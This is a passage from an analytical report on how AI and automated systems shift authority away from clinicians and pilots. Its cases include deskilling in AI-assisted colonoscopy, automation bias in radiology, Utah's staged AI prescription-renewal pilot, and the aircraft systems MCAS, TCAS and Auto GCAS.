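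Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that doctors could miss more adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

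Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been best beforehand. At one clinic, the rate fell from 39.7% to about 28%. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months.

Osmani also doubted that someone could lose decades of skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was also being used to detect polyps. Habit would be a better explanation for the health service, because people can probably correct a habit faster than they can relearn a skill, but it makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed.

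In a letter to the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". A doctor who can count on AI to spot polyps may spend more effort exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They think this is harmful only if the institution lets doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data partly fit this view, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). However, advanced adenomas were so rare in the study that it could easily have missed a real decline. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

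### A Norwegian test with a different result

Nobody has repeated the Polish study exactly. The closest study is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics designed to look for both gains and losses of skill. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. In the Norwegian trial, thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

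| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes small polyps, which a less attentive doctor is probably most likely to miss.

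The trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That group took part for about two years on average, and improvement from ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some harm from the AI.

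*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The present evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak, and the evidence against it isn't much stronger.

### When the AI is wrong

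A doctor can keep all her skill and still be misled by bad advice. Experimenters study this by deliberately showing clinicians wrong AI results.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on finding aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, in brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

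Experience doesn't always protect people well from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with the help of a supposed AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

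*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) recorded people's answers on X-rays before and after they saw the AI's opinion. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points among all participants and by 13.0 among students. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion is therefore only a partial safeguard, since some participants still switched to a wrong answer. The same limit may apply to MASAI's rule of keeping the marks hidden until the end.

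An average can conceal the students' weakness:

average change = share of cases where AI is right × gain − share where it is wrong × loss

If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the whole group gains 0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8, or 11.6 points, and the students gain 10.7. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see two similar improvements, although wrong advice lowers the students' accuracy by twice as much as the whole group's.

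### Sharing out attention and doing the noticing

AI that chooses which images get a second reader still leaves people to find the abnormalities. The Swedish radiologists searched every image they were given, so they kept practising the skill they would need without the program. But if managers respond to a 44% cut in reading by employing fewer radiologists, those who remain may be as skilled as ever yet too few to go back to double reading.

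AI that marks polyps doesn't have to change the number of doctors, because someone still has to do each colonoscopy. But the doctor may search less carefully, which could also make the AI less useful, since it can only mark what the camera shows. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe.

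The two uses overlap in MASAI, where the AI marked suspicious areas as well as sorting scans, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to its success. It also didn't test for deskilling. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. Budzyń and colleagues warn that in colonoscopy trials with this design, exposure to AI may make doctors worse at working without it, which would make AI look better than it is by comparison. The same could have happened in the Swedish trial, and the published results wouldn't reveal it because they compare the two groups with each other, not with the radiologists' work before the trial.

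The benefits also differ. In MASAI, AI saved a great deal of skilled work and was at least as safe by the measure the trial's designers chose. In colonoscopy, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy* (2026), many of the extra growths found with AI are tiny adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet found that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Pedersen and colleagues would give priority for AI to trainees and early-career doctors, who gained most from it in Norway. These groups were also the easiest to mislead in the experiments with wrong advice.

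### How to find out whether a service can work without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation.

Measuring a change in doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate requires a baseline from before the AI was introduced, which many services will soon be unable to collect. A service would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the introduction and 800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. An individual doctor might take years to do that many, so clinics would have to pool their results or use simulated cases as an early warning.

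Breast screening programmes could test radiologists' unaided skill more easily, by regularly giving them old mammograms with known outcomes and no AI scores or marks, and checking how many cancers they find. No patient would lose the benefit of AI. The programme could also include some images with false scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A service can then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. It should break the results down by experience, with a separate group for doctors who have never worked without AI.

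Screening without AI requires enough readers as well as skilled ones. The Swedish figures imply that a programme returning to double reading would need 79% more readings for the same number of women. A service should know how many qualified readers it could call on, how quickly, and how long women would wait for results. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions cyberattacks as one way AI could suddenly become unavailable. An attack could affect every clinic with the same supplier at once, so neighbouring hospitals might be unable to help.

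### The five powers in the clinic

**Setting goals and limits.** A screening programme can balance radiologists' workload against the risk of missed cancers by choosing the AI score at which a second radiologist reads the images. It then has to check that the score still means the same thing. Transpara was calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations in its top band, but only 7.2% of the Swedish examinations were in that band. In colonoscopy there are fewer settings to choose, and the main decision is which doctors use AI and when.

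The performance of AI-assisted screening is hard to monitor. The radiologist can see the image herself, so she has evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. But the service learns about missed cancers only when patients fall ill, perhaps two years later, and by then the software may have worsened or the doctors may have come to trust it too much. The supplier also keeps Transpara's source code secret, so outsiders can test what the software does but can't inspect how it works.

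Clinicians are well placed to overrule the AI. A radiologist has time to disagree with a score, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy can ignore a box on the screen. Social pressure may limit them more than lack of time does. Allan Tucker, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, suggests that agreeing with the AI may feel less risky than having to defend overruling it if something goes wrong.

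When the software in the MASAI trial failed to analyse 342 examinations, radiologists gave them the standard reading instead. This small-scale fallback was possible because the trial was still using double reading for half of the women. A programme that had used AI for everyone for ten years would not have those staff available.

Accountability becomes more concentrated when one reader replaces two. If a low-scoring mammogram did contain a cancer, only one radiologist will be on record as having missed it, even though the programme decided that nobody else would look. That radiologist could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. To prevent this, an inquiry would have to examine the programme's choice of threshold for single reading as well as the reading itself, and the programme would have to record its reasons for that choice.

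## Prescription renewal without a doctor in Utah

In the Swedish and Polish clinics, AI helped clinicians look for disease but left the medical decisions to them. In January 2026, Utah's AI office and Doctronic, a New York company, announced a pilot in which software would eventually decide alone whether a patient can have more of a medicine that a doctor has already prescribed. As of October, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Some early reports had wrongly described the pilot as AI already prescribing with no doctor involved.

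Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. A 2024 state law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular rules for one company for a limited time, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025, the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement that can be extended once by up to 12 months. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) contains the terms and is the signed version despite its title.

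### From the request to the pharmacy

1. The patient opens an account and proves who she is through an outside identity-checking company.
2. She uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, an electronic network with records of dispensed medicines. If she has a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah-licensed doctor takes over.
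4. It asks what the medicine is for and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It can't start a treatment or change a dose.
6. The pharmacist receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong.

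The patient can ask for a human review at any point. Each renewal cost $4 at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

The fourth step depends heavily on what the patient knows. Suppose her kidneys have weakened since her last check-up, so her usual dose of a blood-pressure drug is now too high. She may feel well and truthfully report no problems, and Surescripts will show only that she collects her pills on time. A blood test in her doctor's records might show the problem, but the software can renew the prescription without seeing those records.

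### Which medicines, and how much review

The agreement lists 192 medicines, including statins, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and antidepressants. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026).

The last exclusion was less strict than its wording suggests. After criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It also proposed requiring current laboratory results on file before the software renewed certain blood thinners, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the same memo's argument that full health records add little safety because the list already omits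 the drugs for which they matter most. Based on that argument, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse.

Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
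| Two | The next 1,000 | Review each renewal after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone later | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement sets the first threshold at only 250 patients in total, little more than one for each medicine on the list. Becker's, citing Politico, gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Under the agreement's terms, phase one could easily end before a dangerous error with a rarely used drug appeared.

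### What the first results show

After five months, the state published results that TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| Software's recommendation | Doctor's opinion | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Agrees | 655 |
| Renew | Wants more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
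| Refer to a doctor | Agrees | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thinks the software was too cautious | 87 |

In phase two, the 65 renewals in the second row would have reached the pharmacy before any doctor questioned them. They weren't necessarily dangerous. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah described the risk in cases of disagreement as generally mild, and reported that doctors agreed with the software as often as with one another.

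The comparison is sensible, but the doctors judged each renewal from information the software had gathered. Two doctors who read the same incomplete history may agree with each other and with the software even though all three are wrong. Automation bias could increase agreement further.

The figures published so far also rest on Doctronic's own reports. The state has started an independent evaluation to check the reported data. An outside team tested whether people could manipulate the system and found potential weaknesses. The state thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch. At that point, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits.

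Doctronic's best-known figure is even weaker evidence about renewals. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, although the main diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a long-term medicine is still suitable. Both of the company's founders also co-wrote the study.

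### Access, and what a renewal is for

Supporters point out that many people struggle to see a doctor. The May memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and starts skipping doses. Being able to renew at any hour could prevent that, though nobody has yet measured how often the pilot prevents missed doses.

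They also argue that the alternative is often a hurried approval. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little time for each. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines from the dispensing record alone. By contrast, Doctronic's software must ask the same safety questions every time, stay within a fixed list and log each step of its decision. But the office concedes that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness, so an emergency refill is an imperfect comparison.

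Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked in a letter for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started. They also wrote that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and catch side effects or interactions, and warned that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

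The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review is a good defence of phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. The state's requirement that patients see a clinician at regular intervals is a better answer, because it limits how long anyone can go without an examination. But the agreement doesn't set those intervals, and the office didn't propose specific ones until May, and then only for certain higher-risk drugs.

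John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. Critics fear that people with addictions could trick it into supplying drugs, but the ban on controlled substances largely addresses that concern. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raised a harder problem in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. When a patient mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician must determine whether the medicine is causing it. The software must refer worrying symptoms to a doctor, but it can only do so if it recognises them from what the patient reports.

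### The federal question

A state can waive only its own laws, and *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that federal law also reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The software's classification is also disputed. States regulate the practice of medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a program that prescribes could arguably fall under both.

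Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, says the state is dealing with its side and the FDA will work out its own. The FDA told Politico the matter was outside its remit and has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thinks the agency might defer to Utah or eventually require authorisation. Boyd's position works while the FDA stays out, but the state's agreement would not protect Doctronic if federal officials changed their minds.

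### Delegating in stages

The pilot is an example of *staged delegation*, in which people supervise a system less as they gather evidence that it works. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, phase one is level 5, where the machine acts if a person approves, and phase two is level 7, where it acts and then reports. Staged delegation is much safer than starting with full autonomy, if each stage produces enough evidence to justify the next.

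A simple rule of statistics gives an idea of how much 250 patients can prove. If reviewers find no serious errors, then with 95% confidence:

true rate of serious errors < about 3 ÷ number of patients reviewed

After 250 patients, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. After all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit falls to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often doctors make such errors, which the pilot should measure too.

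Phase three is weaker at finding rare mistakes. If the software makes one serious mistake a month and doctors check a random 5% of renewals, they will take 20 months on average to come across the first one. It would be better to check a larger share of renewals for riskier medicines and a smaller share for vitamin supplements.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing threshold and does not specify a result that would send the software back to an earlier phase. The office could order such a return because it can impose extra safeguards at any time. However, setting the trigger in advance would make bad results harder to explain away. In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

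Staged delegation can also expand into new tasks. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the original received. In Utah, the office's director can amend Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. The state has also approved a separate app from Nolla Health, which has offered first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels since 5 October 2026.

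The newer agreements correct some of the earlier weaknesses. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI, which will refill medicines for people with long-term conditions, needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

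### Who gains authority and who loses it

The state's AI office gains the most influence. It decides which rules to waive, receives monthly figures on the software's decisions and can end the pilot. The licensing board lost influence at first because the state treats it as an advisory body, but its role in the Nolla pilot restores some of it.

Doctronic gains authority over a decision that doctors used to make. It designs the questions and turns clinical guidelines into rules for the software. The agreement requires the reviewing doctors to have a Utah licence, but not to be independent of the company.

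Patients gain control over when and where they renew a medicine, but the agreement exempts the software from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. The next doctor may learn of the renewal only from the patient or a dispensing record.

The original prescriber loses authority because the process has no step for asking her. If she prescribed 90 days' supply so that the patient would come back for an examination, the software might renew the prescription and defeat her purpose without anyone knowing. A doctor who approves refills without reading the requests loses less, since she was barely using her authority. Letting prescribers mark a prescription "do not renew without me" would protect those who want to see the patient again, without adding work for those who don't review refills.

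### The five powers over a renewal

Utah can set firm limits on the software and has already tightened them by removing one medicine from the list, according to the state's slides, or two, according to HealthDay. The state has less control over the clinical rules the software applies within those limits. A pharmacist interviewed by Healthesystems noted that Doctronic hadn't published exactly which clinical factors it evaluates.

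Harm from these renewals is difficult to detect because hospital staff who treat a patient after she collapses may not know that software renewed her prescription. Doctronic must report harm it becomes aware of, but the state also needs a way to find cases the company doesn't hear about, for example by comparing renewals with hospital admissions.

In phase one, a doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient receives it. In phase two, she may find the mistake after the patient has taken the first pills, so whether she catches it in time depends on the drug and on how quickly she reviews the renewal. The office or the company can end the whole agreement at any time, for any reason.

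Utah can still manage without the software, because doctors and pharmacists handle refills in the usual way. That would become harder if clinics cut the staff who do this work. People with no regular doctor, the group the pilot is most meant to help, would have the most trouble.

Accountability is still unsettled. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But in May, the office found that the company's terms of service claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Each renewal carries a doctor's name, and the licensing division has agreed not to discipline the doctor merely for lending it, provided she had no direct contact with the patient. This protects her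 from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also means the name on the prescription may belong to someone who made no decision about it.

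## Aircraft systems that act against or instead of the pilot

A pilot close to the ground, or on course to hit another aircraft, may have only seconds to act, less time than a doctor has to object to Utah's renewal software. Engineers have therefore built systems that take the controls or issue instructions that take precedence over an air traffic controller's. One of these systems pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners while their pilots fought it, and 346 people died. Another takes control of F-16 fighters without waiting for the pilot's approval, and the US Air Force credits it with saving at least 12 pilots.

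Both systems take the controls, so that alone can't determine whether pilots lose authority. Pilots' authority depends more on what they know about the system, how much it can do and whether they can stop it.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, these engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack got too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

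The FAA (2020) describes the fault in the review that let the aircraft return to service. It developed in five steps:

1. One sensor reported a high angle of attack that wasn't real. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one of them at a time.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser and the nose went down.
3. The pilot pressed a switch to move the stabiliser back.
4. Releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, if the sensor still gave the false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
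5. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. After several commands, the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling the control column.

If each automatic command tilts the stabiliser by two degrees and a short press of the switch reverses only one, the stabiliser is five degrees out of position after five rounds. A pilot can prevent this build-up by holding the switch until the aircraft is balanced again, but must do so every few seconds while the same false reading sets off other warnings.

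Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A repairer had miscalibrated its replacement sensor. Most MAX pilots didn't know at the time that MCAS existed, because Boeing hadn't described it in their manuals or training. The cockpit message warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

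Pilots could override the system by cutting the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. The written procedure was not enough protection, because a crew still had to recognise the fault among several alarms and act before the stabiliser had moved too far.

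### What the redesign changed

MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It stops because a disagreement between two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. It can be allowed to stop because tests found the aircraft's basic stall behaviour acceptable with MCAS off. A function that an aircraft couldn't fly without would need some way to identify the bad sensor, such as a third sensor.

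MCAS also activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column. The message warning that the angle-of-attack sensors disagree works on every aircraft. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required pilots to train on MCAS.

These changes are based on a requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is a much better rule than the autopilot standard Elish criticised, which relies on the pilot taking over in time.

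The FAA had approved the original design, so it had an interest in how people judged the failure and the repair. EASA, its European counterpart, carried out its own extended design review and summarised it in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Boeing says in *737 Updates* that pilots will "continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time". "Continue" is accurate because pilots had that formal authority before the crashes, but the redesign gave them a realistic chance of using it.

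### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. Technical work had disabled his direct telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual conflict alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone.

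Both aircraft had TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. For two aircraft on a direct collision course:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

At that altitude, TCAS announces nearby traffic when the time falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at about 365 metres a second, so at 35 seconds they were about 13 kilometres apart.

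TCAS gives the pilots instructions and they fly the manoeuvre themselves, so it can take authority away from the controller on the ground but not directly from the pilots.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev has just begun its descent |
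| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is following TCAS, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

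The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. They would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev might have passed safely beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The FAA case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that both crews followed their own airline's procedures. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding a collision, while the Boeing operator's manual gave priority to TCAS.

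### The order of precedence

The right rule was already in some documents but not others. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2002) pointed out in an August 2002 letter to governments that, under its 1997 training guidance, pilots were to follow TCAS when a controller contradicted it. The manufacturer's guide, however, described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first.

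There had been a warning in January 2001, when the crew of a Japan Air Lines 747 followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while their TCAS was directing a climb. The other aircraft was also descending, in line with its own TCAS. The crews could see each other and swerved in time, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. The Japanese investigators dated their report 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003).

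The stricter procedures took effect in 2003. ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003) requires a pilot to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and it forbids ever manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory. Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS, because avoiding another aircraft must not cause a different crash. Once the pilot has reported the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions.

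TCAS instructions take precedence over the controller's because the controller doesn't know about them until a pilot reports them. An instruction that looks sensible on the controller's radar may send an aircraft into the path of another that is already avoiding it. The same text preserves the captain's "full authority" to choose the best way to avoid a collision. This partly conflicts with a ban on manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it is useful if TCAS is wrong.

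Many pilots still don't follow the rule properly. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, of radar recordings from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, reports that they moved in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Responses improved after 12 seconds, but almost a third were still incorrect.

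Some of these deviations may be small or harmless, and FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol conceded its study couldn't directly determine whether they made flying less safe. But they show that the rule, agreed after 71 deaths, isn't enough to ensure that a surprised pilot reacts correctly.

Engineers have responded by making TCAS more tolerant of mistakes. A later version, published in 2008, reverses its instructions in more of the situations where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. Airbus also promotes a function that helps crews follow the advisory using the autopilot or the guidance on their displays. If pilots usually let the autopilot respond, TCAS will come closer to controlling the aircraft, leaving the captain to decide whether to stop it.

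### The F-16's last-moment rescue

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may be concentrating on a target, or they may have lost consciousness because a tight turn drained blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

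The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't need to do anything but can override the system, as Defence Blog reports.

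The late timing also prevents most nuisance activations, meaning rescues that nobody needed. The height at which a pull-up or a warning must come is:

height needed = sink rate × reaction time + height lost in the pull-up + safety margin

In a hypothetical case, an F-16 dives at 200 metres a second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, and loses 100 metres of height every second. A pull-up at five times the force of gravity takes less than three seconds and uses about 140 metres of height. With a safety margin of 50 metres, an automatic system that reacts at once can start the pull-up as late as 190 metres above the ground. If a pilot needs three seconds to react, a warning has to come at 490 metres.

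Suppose the pilot is practising an attack and plans to pull out at 300 metres. The warning would sound on every run, and he would soon want to switch it off. The automatic system has the authority to act, but here it would interfere less than a system that can only warn, because he would pull up long before it had to do anything.

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists activating only when necessary ahead of preventing collisions in its requirements for the system. Waiting until activation is necessary leaves a thin margin for error. In the example, the rescue might come too late if the map or the aircraft's estimated position were wrong by more than 50 metres.

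The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the higher figures may be newer. DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save 10 people over the F-16's remaining life.

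The developer and the air force have reasons to count "saves" generously, and each one depends on a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. In some cases there is little doubt. Edwards Air Force Base describes a trainee who lost consciousness and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

### Autoland in Colorado

Garmin's emergency Autoland takes over for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. Garmin designed it mainly for passengers whose only pilot has collapsed. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself.

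On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland turned itself on after the cabin of a Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost pressure. The aircraft was flying from Aspen towards Denver with two pilots and no passengers. According to its owner, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st emergency use* (2025), the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks, then left Autoland on. The system landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. Garmin called this Autoland's first use in an emergency.

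Early reports, including Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, described the pilot as incapacitated. The owner later said both pilots had been conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). The owner told King Air Magazine that the pilots let the system fly and land the plane, tried to communicate as far as it allowed, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

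If that account is right, Autoland gave the pilots an extra option without removing any they already had. Leaving it on was reasonable. Lack of oxygen can impair judgement before people notice it, so even a pilot who felt well had reason to doubt his own judgement.

The evidence is still slight. There has been only one flight, and the account of what happened in the cockpit comes from a company with an interest in defending its crew. The landing also didn't show what would happen if Autoland made a mistake that nobody on board could correct.

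### What separates a rescue from a struggle

| | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS now | Auto GCAS | Autoland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
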